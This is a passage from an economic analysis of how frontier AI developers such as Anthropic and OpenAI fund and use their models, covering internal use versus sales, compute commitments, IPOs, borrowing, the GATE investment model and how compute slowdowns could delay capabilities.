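| 5 | $20 million | $4 million |

A developer that was the only one trading with its model would make $100 million. If it sold the model to five firms, it could charge them at most $20 million in total. It could instead sell exclusive access to one firm, but that firm would want to keep some of the profit. The firm would also have to trust the developer not to trade with the model or sell it to anyone else.

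In the earlier example of ten investment banks, the total gain rose as more banks got the model, so selling widely was better. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on where the profit comes from. Traders looking for mispriced shares compete over the same mistakes. But an insurer that processes claims more cheaply saves money even if other insurers do the same, though competition may force it to pass the savings on to customers. Drug discovery combines both cases, since two companies may race for the same patent but there are many diseases to work on.

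Trading could also fund only a limited amount of development. By one rough estimate, trading firms together bring in about $200 billion a year in revenue, and a single firm can bring in as much as $50 billion. Even if trading cost it nothing, a developer would need a tenth of the industry's revenue to cover a $20 billion development budget, or a quarter to cover $50 billion. Trading would also become less lucrative as the developer's models corrected prices faster.

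### Reasons to keep selling

A developer that refuses to sell its best model may lose customers to a competitor with a similar one. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each would need to spend $10 million to start selling. A single seller would take in $100 million after running costs. If several sold, competition would push the price down to running costs, and each would lose its $10 million.

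All five might then prefer a market with no sellers to a price war. But any one of them can make $90 million by being the first to sell. They would all hold back only if each expected the others to follow quickly and start a price war. That seems unlikely, because a basic service may be cheap to set up and the first seller can keep many of its users. ChatGPT, for example, remained popular after competitors developed similar models.

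Developers are also limited by their staff. Anthropic has more than twice as many large customers as employees, and it would need far more people to run competing businesses in all their industries. Building a model also takes different skills from using one in a bank or a hospital. Executives at an AI company might not understand why work in another industry is slow, and so could manage it badly.

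This limit would matter less if AI could run most of a business. A developer could then hire a few capable people, give them its best model and own each new company outright. However, outsiders would find it hard to check what such companies were doing, and secrecy would make it easier for managers to exaggerate their results.

Kantrowitz expects that developers who withhold their best models would also lose much of the revenue they earn from companies that connect their own software to the models. He considers this a serious concern for developers preparing to sell shares to the public.

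Anthropic now has public shareholders. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 and began trading on November 19. These shareholders have little power to force Anthropic to sell a model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. But shareholders who expected lower revenue could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

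In a July interview, Sam Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best models from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, adding that concentrated power over AI was "a terrifying thing". OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary subscribers, which fits what he said. But Altman had called advertising a last resort less than two years before OpenAI started showing ads, so his current view is weak evidence of what the company would do under financial pressure.

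### How long models stay inside the company

Both leading developers have used or tested a model for some time before the public could buy it.

| | Known to exist inside the company | Selected organizations | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | February 2026 | April | June |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | By August 2026 | September 3 | September, within days |

In October, Dario Amodei gave the February date while defending Anthropic's safety record, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). He said Anthropic waited until June because it needed stronger safeguards against hacking. He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

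Anthropic's staff had the model during at least part of that time. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports a March poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and notes that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Because the comparison was with no AI, the poll doesn't measure how much more the staff gained from Mythos Preview than outsiders did from the models on sale.

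According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6 Astra had also helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics before its launch. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes an evaluation that can block a model before staff are allowed to use it, so the developer doesn't benefit from a model for the whole delay before its public release. Safety worries can also stop a release at a late stage. In September, OpenAI pulled a planned model release, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays to GPT-6.1.

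Both companies gave safety reasons for the delay, and both put the models on general sale once they considered their safeguards ready. A developer mainly interested in exclusive use would have had good reason to wait longer. Some people believe that developers are keeping models for longer to use them for research, but these cases don't establish that. Amodei has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, but Anthropic did give up months of sales.

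The same delay matters more when models improve faster. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. At the current pace, a model that a developer holds back for four months can handle tasks about twice as long as those the developer's commercial models can handle. At the earlier pace, the tasks would have been only about 50% longer.

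### Using AI to build better AI

Developers' use of AI in their own research is much better documented than any business they might run with it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The 90% in the title of Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, matches an estimate by Anthropic's leaders that also covers scripts and experimental code.

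Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure. According to IT之家's Chinese report on it, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had automated.

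By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, even though AI research is the business Anthropic knows best. That is a reason not to expect its models to run a drug company soon, although the share of work that Claude leads has grown very quickly.

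An Anthropic model produced these ratings, which is a reason for caution. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also argues that the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research is moving. Having AI changes which work a company chooses to do. Anthropic's staff, for example, now build tools that nobody would have had time to make before.

An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what internal use can be worth. The company asked Claude agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

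At the margins described earlier, customers would have paid between $45,000 and $120,000 for AI work that used the same compute. A useful research result could easily be worth more than that. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Suppose a project takes ten days, with six spent writing code and four waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project still takes five and a half days, so it finishes less than twice as fast. Anthropic has reached a similar limit, as its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

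AI-driven research has so far used a fairly small part of Anthropic's compute. It took about 12% of the company's research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research used about two-thirds of all the company's compute, AI-driven research used about 8% of the total.

Anthropic has told investors that it expects much more from internal use of its models. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as describing a core business plan of "closing the loop", meaning that AI would develop its own successors. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. He may be putting it more strongly than the company would, but his reading suggests that Anthropic sees internal use partly as a way to keep its customers.

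As in trading, a developer could build a lead and charge for it if it alone could speed up its research with AI. But if all the leading developers get the same speed-up, each has to use AI just to keep up, and customers receive much of the benefit through better or cheaper models.

### Moving into customers' markets

Developers have started to compete with companies that use their models. Kantrowitz cites Claude Code, Claude Design and a ChatGPT app that now includes OpenAI's coding tools. A company that builds a coding assistant on Claude has to compete with Claude Code. A developer can lose sales by competing with its customers, as Anthropic found with the contract-review company Spellbook.

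Anthropic and OpenAI have added their own products while continuing to sell access to their models. Programmers can use Claude Code with models that other software companies can also pay to use, so these products don't show that developers are keeping their best models for themselves.

The evidence from other industries is weaker. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which could plausibly help it discover drugs, but the purchase doesn't show that Anthropic will keep a model back for that purpose. People have also claimed that AI developers are working with trading firms, which would fit ordinary sales just as well as internal use. The claim that Safe Superintelligence, a research company, trades with its own models is only a rumor.

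### Who would pay before internal use produced income

Internal use brings in no revenue at first, but AI that speeds up research can lower the cost of developing a model or help the developer earn more later. If AI cut research costs by 20%, Anthropic could save about $4 billion a year on a $20 billion research budget, or do 25% more research for the same money. A developer trying to stay ahead would probably choose the extra research, so it would still need the full $20 billion.

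Customers can pay for much of the development of new models as long as the developer keeps selling them, but they pay less if it holds back its best one. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic made about $3.4 billion a month in gross profit in the autumn of 2026. If holding back its best model cost it a quarter of its sales for four months, it would lose roughly one month's gross profit, and exclusive use of the model would have to be worth more than that to justify the decision.

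A business outside AI could take much longer to make a profit. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new drug that earns a $3 billion profit ten years later. At a discount rate of 20% a year, that profit is worth about $485 million today, so the developer should not make the investment. Trading could make a profit much sooner, but the developer would need money to trade with and could lose it.

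Companies such as Google and Meta could pay for internal use with their advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI would depend on investors. Anthropic had $131 billion before its stock market listing. Selling the new shares it planned to offer at $83 each would bring that to nearly $200 billion before fees.

If Anthropic stopped selling its models altogether, that money would cover less than three years of compute at the $69.8 billion the company has committed for the next year. It would also cover only about a third of the $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which describes the company's plans to set up its own data centers.

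Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers' building plans already cost far more than their current profits. Based on Anthropic's experience, it still argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But Anthropic raised its money while its sales were growing quickly. A developer that gave up such sales would have to ask investors to fund both its research and its new businesses, with much less evidence that either would make money.

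## How investors decide when returns are uncertain

An investor may have good reason to delay paying for a project even if they expect it to make money on average. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their theory applies when investors can't get their money back, don't know how the project will turn out, and can learn more by waiting. Anyone who invests immediately gives up the chance to learn more before deciding, and the value of that chance is called the option value of waiting.

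Suppose a data center costs $100 billion and has an even chance of being worth $250 billion or nothing. Building it now is worth $25 billion on average:

*½ × $250 billion − $100 billion = $25 billion*

Now suppose the investor will know the outcome in a year and can still build at the same cost. If the news is good, the investor builds and makes $150 billion. If it is bad, the investor spends nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth about $68 billion:

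*½ × ($250 billion − $100 billion) ÷ 1.10 ≈ $68 billion*

Half the time, waiting saves the investor from losing $100 billion, which is worth $50 billion on average. The year's delay costs about $7 billion of that. The option value of waiting is the difference, about $43 billion.

Building now can be the better choice if competitors would otherwise build first and take many of the customers. A data center that starts a year late might then be worth only $150 billion, which makes waiting worth about $23 billion, slightly less than building now. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of success.

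| Chance of success | Build now | Wait, prize stays at $250 billion | Wait, prize falls to $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $55 billion | $18 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $68 billion | $23 billion |
| 70% | $75 billion | $95 billion | $32 billion |
| 90% | $125 billion | $123 billion | $41 billion |

The project is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 40%. But if waiting merely delays the prize, building now is better only when the chance is above 88%. If waiting also cuts the prize to $150 billion, that threshold falls to 49%. So two investors who agree about the chance of success can make opposite decisions if they disagree about how much of the prize competitors would take while they wait.

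Building early is also safer if the investor can resell the data center. If the investor could recover $60 billion after a failure, building now would be worth $55 billion on average, which is still less than the $68 billion from waiting. The investor would have to recover about $86 billion of the original $100 billion for building now to be the better choice.

Waiting also helps only if somebody finds out whether the project works, and nobody will if every investor waits. Investors can get around this by running a trial. If building a $10 billion data center would show within a year whether the project works, building it first would be worth about $58 billion on average, more than twice as much as building the whole project at once. Frontier development has worked a little like this, since each model costs much more than the last and investors learn something from its sales about demand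 for the next one. But strong sales of a $1 billion model don't prove that customers will pay for a $10 billion one.

### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

Data centers take a year or two to build, so developers can't wait for the answer as the investor in the example does. They have to order compute for customers they don't yet have. In his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei explained why this kept Anthropic from buying as much compute as its growth seemed to justify.

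Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was at an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over the five-year contract Amodei assumed. The table shows what would have happened if revenue had grown more slowly.

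| Revenue growth | Annual rate, end of 2026 | Annual rate, end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with $800 billion of revenue, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The danger he describes exists even if AI meets everyone's expectations. In the last row, revenue still reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2028, but the company has already failed by then.

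Dwarkesh Patel objected that a company gains a lot from buying $1 trillion of compute if its competitor is buying that much. Amodei agreed that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Patel's objection matches the part of the data center example where the prize shrinks while a company waits. The example doesn't include the risk Amodei raised, that a company could go bankrupt and lose every later chance to invest.

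Events since then have been close to the optimistic row. By Sacra's estimate, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by October. The company had ordered less compute than it needed, so it had to rent more on short terms in the third quarter, at an extra cost of roughly $1.7 billion by the earlier estimate. It probably also turned away some customers. Its caution was expensive, but Anthropic could easily survive the losses. Amodei's argument would be weaker if no spare compute had been available to rent, because the company would then have lost far more sales.

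EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a more specific rule that Amodei gave at a conference in December 2025. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects to grow faster than that about nine times in ten.

This is much more cautious than a company would be if it cared only about average profit. Suppose a dollar of compute brings in $2.50 if a customer wants it and nothing otherwise. Ordering a dollar too little costs the company $1.50 in lost profit, and ordering a dollar too much costs it $1. It would maximize its average profit by ordering enough for the 60th percentile of demand. Ordering only enough for the 10th percentile makes sense if an unneeded dollar of compute does nine times as much harm as a missing one, which could be true if overordering threatens the company's survival.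 Amodei may have meant, more loosely, that Anthropic should still be able to pay its bills in the bad scenario.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has still committed to spending $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, according to its November 2 filing. Most of this is for future computing capacity (compute) and the infrastructure that supports it. The next version of the filing, eight days later, raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, which would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

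The payments are spread over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, it averages about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by a little over half from its third-quarter level to match that, before paying staff or other expenses. That is plausible for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, but Anthropic could not go long without growth and still cover these payments from revenue.

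In the theory, what matters is how much of its commitments Anthropic could get out of. Some contracts may require payment even if the company doesn't use the capacity, while others are more flexible. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the total, or about 24%, is subject to conditions or termination rights. Anthropic may therefore be able to wait before deciding on that share, though ending a contract could still cost money, and some of the conditions may depend on the supplier instead of Anthropic.

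### OpenAI's cash forecast

OpenAI's plans have become public through leaks. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported on a presentation that the company had prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, sets the figures beside OpenAI's earlier ones:

| OpenAI's projections | Earlier figure | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash outflow, 2026–2030 | $305 billion (May) | $278 billion |
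| Compute and infrastructure to 2030 | about $600 billion (February) | $856 billion |

The February figure may have covered only compute, so part of the increase could reflect a change in definition. The outflow is negative free cash flow, the amount by which a company's spending on operations and equipment exceeds the cash it takes in. The outflow can fall while the compute bill rises because partners pay for much of the construction. If a partner borrows $50 billion to build a data center and rents it to OpenAI, OpenAI's cash flow shows only the rent. Investors as a whole therefore have more money at risk than the $278 billion suggests.

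Customers would have to supply most of the money. The July presentation projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, up from $284 billion in OpenAI's earlier forecast. If revenue grew steadily, by about 77% a year, it would total roughly $760 billion over the five years, with more than 70% of that coming in 2029 and 2030.

This makes the plan very sensitive to a delay. If OpenAI spent what it planned but its growth started a year late, its revenue would be $36 billion again in 2027 and would not reach $350 billion until 2031. Its total revenue through 2030 would be $314 billion lower than planned, and the outflow would more than double, to about $592 billion. In practice, OpenAI would cut spending long before that, but it could cut only what it had not yet promised to pay.

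Forecasts of OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 have already changed a lot. Early in the year, the company was projected to burn $14 billion, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that by December the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The new 2026 figure is about 80% higher than an earlier forecast, so that forecast must have been around $25 billion. If the July total assumed that earlier figure, the extra $20 billion alone would bring the outflow to 2030 back up to nearly $300 billion.

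### Selling stock

Developers can raise the missing money by selling stock, which suits uncertain projects because the company never has to pay shareholders back. Shareholders share in the gains if the project succeeds, but if it fails they lose their money and can't force the company into bankruptcy to recover it.

Anthropic has used this method on a very large scale. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, so those investors received about 7% of the company. It went public in November, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of those shares, and existing holders sold the rest and kept the proceeds. The sale came to $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous largest IPO was SpaceX's, which raised $75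 billion in June.

The banks that handled the sale then bought another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed on November 20. Anthropic therefore received about $91.6 billion from the offering before fees. It also sold stock privately at the same time, in a deal EconoTimes had reported a week earlier as worth $26 billion. With the $131 billion it already had, these sales would give the company roughly $250 billion, a little over half of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030.

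When investors lose confidence, a company has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount. A company that needs $50 billion and is worth $1 trillion can raise the money by selling about 5% of itself. If its value before the sale falls to $200 billion, it has to give the new shareholders 20%. A company can also run short of investors. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic received 74% of all venture capital invested in February 2026. That left them little room to raise more from the same investors, which is one reason to sell shares to the public.

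### Borrowing

Loans are a poor way to fund a project that may be worth nothing. Suppose someone lends the whole $100 billion for the data center in the example. The borrower can repay only if the project succeeds, which happens half the time. For the lender to earn 10% on average, the borrower has to promise $220 billion, nearly the entire prize. Few lenders or borrowers would agree to such a loan.

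So companies with other sources of income do most of the borrowing. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Together with chip makers and data center operators, they are borrowing more than the governments of some large rich countries, including the United Kingdom.

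Special purpose vehicles, companies set up to own a single project, do much of the rest of the borrowing. One might borrow $20 billion to build a data center. Lenders agree because a hyperscaler has signed a lease or promised to cover the losses if the tenant stops paying. The $20 billion doesn't appear among the hyperscaler's debts, but the hyperscaler may still end up paying it. The Bank estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

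Lenders may also be able to seize the chips if a borrower fails, but a borrower is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used chips are worth least. In early December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips, although demand for AI was still growing.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

Companies that sell chips or compute have a reason to invest even when other investors hesitate, since some of the money comes back to them as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The developer gets the chips it needs, and the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in the developer, even though no outside customer has yet paid for any AI.

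Microsoft is the best-known case, as both a part-owner of OpenAI and its largest supplier. Axios mentions reports that Microsoft also sells OpenAI compute below the market rate, which would be another form of funding. Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock, which it says belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". The stock lets these partners share in Anthropic's profits, and it generally becomes voting stock if they sell it to an unrelated buyer.

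People on Wall Street call such deals circular financing, usually as a criticism. The deals can make sense, because a supplier often understands its customer's business better than a bank does. They work if the developer's customers eventually pay enough to cover the compute. Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so most of the money now comes from outside these deals. OpenAI still relies much more on investors.

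If an AI developer's sales fall, a chip maker that owns a stake in it loses part of the stake's value and also loses the developer's next order. Shares in both companies depend on the same sales, so owning both may protect an investor less than they expect.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that these arrangements connect so many lenders and companies that trouble in one place is more likely to spread to others. It also warns that the commitments could come under strain if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue.

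In the week before the report, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar, and then recovered part of it. Some hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares made the fall larger by selling to reduce their debts. Other markets were barely affected, but the Bank thinks a more severe fall could force the same funds to sell government bonds too.

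The Bank also notes that companies are borrowing so much to build AI data centers that they may be pushing up interest rates around the world, including the rates on their own loans. A higher rate makes revenue that arrives in 2030 worth less today, which hurts projects with distant payoffs the most.

The Bank says that AI investment has supported global growth and that the British financial system has been resilient so far. Its job is to consider what happens if revenue disappoints, and it doesn't try to estimate how likely that is.

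### The case for investing far more

Epoch AI's GATE model, whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, leads to a very different worry. It is a computer simulation of the world economy in which AI gradually takes over human work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that introduced it, describes a loop with three steps:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient.
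2. With more compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people do for a living.
3. Output grows, and part of the increase goes into more investment.

An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between investment and consumption, aiming for the highest total value of consumption over time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that, with the standard settings, the planner would invest $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data center project is 2% of that investment.

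The number is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, reaching that point six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion. The planner therefore pays for compute long before AI produces much of value.

Potlogea and Ho then relaxed the model's assumptions. They first allowed for companies capturing only part of the benefits of the research they pay for, which barely changed the initial investment. They then made the planner unsure how far automation could go, with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could do all of them. Investment fell by more than a third, from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $15.6 trillion. That is still 24 times the $650 billion that JPMorgan expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026.

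The way the planner learns helps explain why doubt doesn't reduce investment further. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes possible paths linking compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The paths are identical at first, and then the pessimistic ones level off. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner can't tell the two paths apart until AI has reached 30% of tasks. If a larger model then does more than that, the planner knows that full automation is possible and revises its plans. The planner learns nothing by waiting. It has to pay to train a larger model to find out, whereas the investor in the data center example could learn for free.

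### How far to trust the result

In its documentation, Epoch AI calls these numbers conditional forecasts, meaning that they show what would happen if the assumptions were true. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, as it does in the standard simulation.

In every GATE simulation, full automation turns out to be possible, though the planner may fear that AI will stall at 30% of tasks. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much the world loses by being too cautious when full automation is possible, but not how much investors lose if they spend $15 trillion and AI stalls.

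The planner also has advantages that no company has. It counts every benefit to consumers as its own, whereas a developer earns only what customers pay. The adjustment for lost benefits may have made so little difference because it applies to research on chips and software, but not to the compute itself. The planner also has no lenders, so if full automation comes three years late, people consume less for a while and the planner carries on, whereas a developer that made the same mistake would be bankrupt.

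Potlogea and Ho admit they don't fully understand why real investment is so far below the level in the model. They suggest several reasons, including fear of future regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, and the extra cost of automating physical work. They also note that some AI researchers find the model too cautious because it leaves out the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software without more compute.

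### Too little investment or a bubble

Potlogea and Ho conclude that if GATE is even close to right, the world is probably investing too little in AI. Others think AI is in a bubble, with companies and investors spending money in expectation of revenue that will never arrive. They can point to OpenAI's losses, the circular deals, and the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given level of performance.

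Both sides can accept all of these facts. What separates them is mostly one assumption, the chance that more compute will soon let AI do nearly all the work that people are paid for. Suppose the industry spends $5 trillion. If AI gets that far, investors receive profits worth $50 trillion today. If AI stalls as a very good tool for programmers and office workers, they receive $2 trillion. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the odds:

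| Chance of nearly full automation | Average value of the profits | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.0 trillion | −$2.0 trillion |
| 6.25% | $5.0 trillion | None |
| 10% | $6.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 50% | $26 trillion | $21 trillion |

If AI has a 2% chance of achieving full automation, the spending on it is a bubble, but if the chance is 10%, the world should probably spend more. Nobody can estimate the chance accurately enough to tell which figure is closer, and Potlogea and Ho's more cautious test uses 50%, far above both. An investor who doubts that AI can achieve full automation at all will find GATE's result irrelevant, however carefully Epoch AI built the rest of the model.

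The result also depends on how much of the gain investors keep. If competition forced developers to pass most of it on to customers, so that full automation was worth $10 trillion to investors instead of $50 trillion, the chance of full automation would have to be 37.5% for the spending to break even. Society could then be investing too little while investors were losing money.

A crash wouldn't settle the dispute either, because a good investment that failed would look exactly like a bubble afterward. At a 10% chance of success, the investment is a good one on average, but investors lose $3 trillion nine times out of ten.

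Amodei's behavior suggests that timing explains part of the gap between GATE and the real world. He told Patel he found it hard to imagine AI not producing trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030, which puts him much closer to GATE's planner than to the skeptics. Yet he would not order $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027. This argument about timing applies less to Google or Meta, whose advertising profits could carry them through a few years of disappointing AI revenue.

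## How scarce capital would slow or concentrate development

If investors stopped providing new capital, a developer could pay for development only from its savings and the revenue left after other expenses. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. If it spends about $50 billion a year on research and development, as estimated earlier, its budget is $12.5 billion a quarter. Eliminating the loss by cutting only that budget would leave $1.6 billion a quarter for research and development. OpenAI would also cut marketing and free use, but its research would still shrink a great deal. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the same quarter, so it could have kept its budget steady without outside money, but it couldn't have kept quadrupling its compute every year.

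### What would stop and what would continue

Companies would first delay the data centers they had not begun to build, and would finish most of those under construction. If a $10 billion data center needs another $4 billion, its owner should complete it as long as the finished center will be worth more than $4 billion, even if the owner never recovers the full $10 billion. Construction takes a year or two, so new capacity would keep opening for some time after investors lost interest.

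Training budgets would stop growing next. A developer can train a larger model on the chips it has, but only by running them for longer. If its latest training run took three months, a run with four times as much computation would take a year. Few developers would tie up their best chips for that long, so most would train models of a similar size with better methods. Releases would be less frequent, and each would probably improve less on the last.

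Existing models would stay on sale because their developers have already paid to train them and customers pay more than the answers cost to produce. Even a bankruptcy would not necessarily interrupt the service. Suppose a data center that cost $10 billion brings in $2 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. The $1 billion profit may be too small to repay the lenders, but a buyer who paid them $4 billion for the data center would earn 25% a year by keeping it open. No one could withdraw the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

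A funding collapse would therefore slow AI development but not end it. Users who cost more than they bring in, such as free users and the heaviest users on flat-fee plans, would notice first, because a developer short of cash would tighten their limits or show them more ads. Companies that pay by usage would mainly notice a delay in the next model.

### How fast compute would keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, already well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

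The estimate covers newly added chips, so total capacity would keep growing even if sales stopped growing. The table shows how fast, assuming sales had previously grown 2.5-fold a year for some time and no chips wear out.

| Sales of new chips | Growth in total capacity, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| Stay at the current level | 82% | 45% | 31% |
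| Fall by half, then stay there | 41% | 29% | 23% |

Scarce capital would threaten the largest data centers more than the world's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips that month to 300,000 by June 2025. Larger sites make it easier to train more capable models, so canceling a few projects could slow progress in the most capable models even while total capacity kept growing.

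### From slower compute to later capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later new AI capabilities would arrive if growth in computing power slowed. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure.

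In their theory, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. With the values given in the paper, this leads to two equations:

*Growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)*

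*Growth in algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth in experimental compute*

Growth here is a continuous rate, so slowing from fourfold to twofold a year halves it. If growth in both training and experimental compute halves, algorithmic progress also slows by half, and so does growth in the time horizon. With compute growing fourfold a year, the equations give a time horizon that doubles about every seven months, which is what METR measured from 2019 to 2025. With twofold growth, it would double about every 14 months.

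The 0.45 means that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, lets a model do tasks 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for that, the projected delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

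They then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period.

The forecast dates are probably too late. OpenAI has since raised its planned spending, and time horizons now double about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The proportional rule is more useful than the dates. If halving compute growth still halves the pace of progress, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight, and a milestone six doublings away would take four years instead of two.

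### Whether better algorithms need more compute

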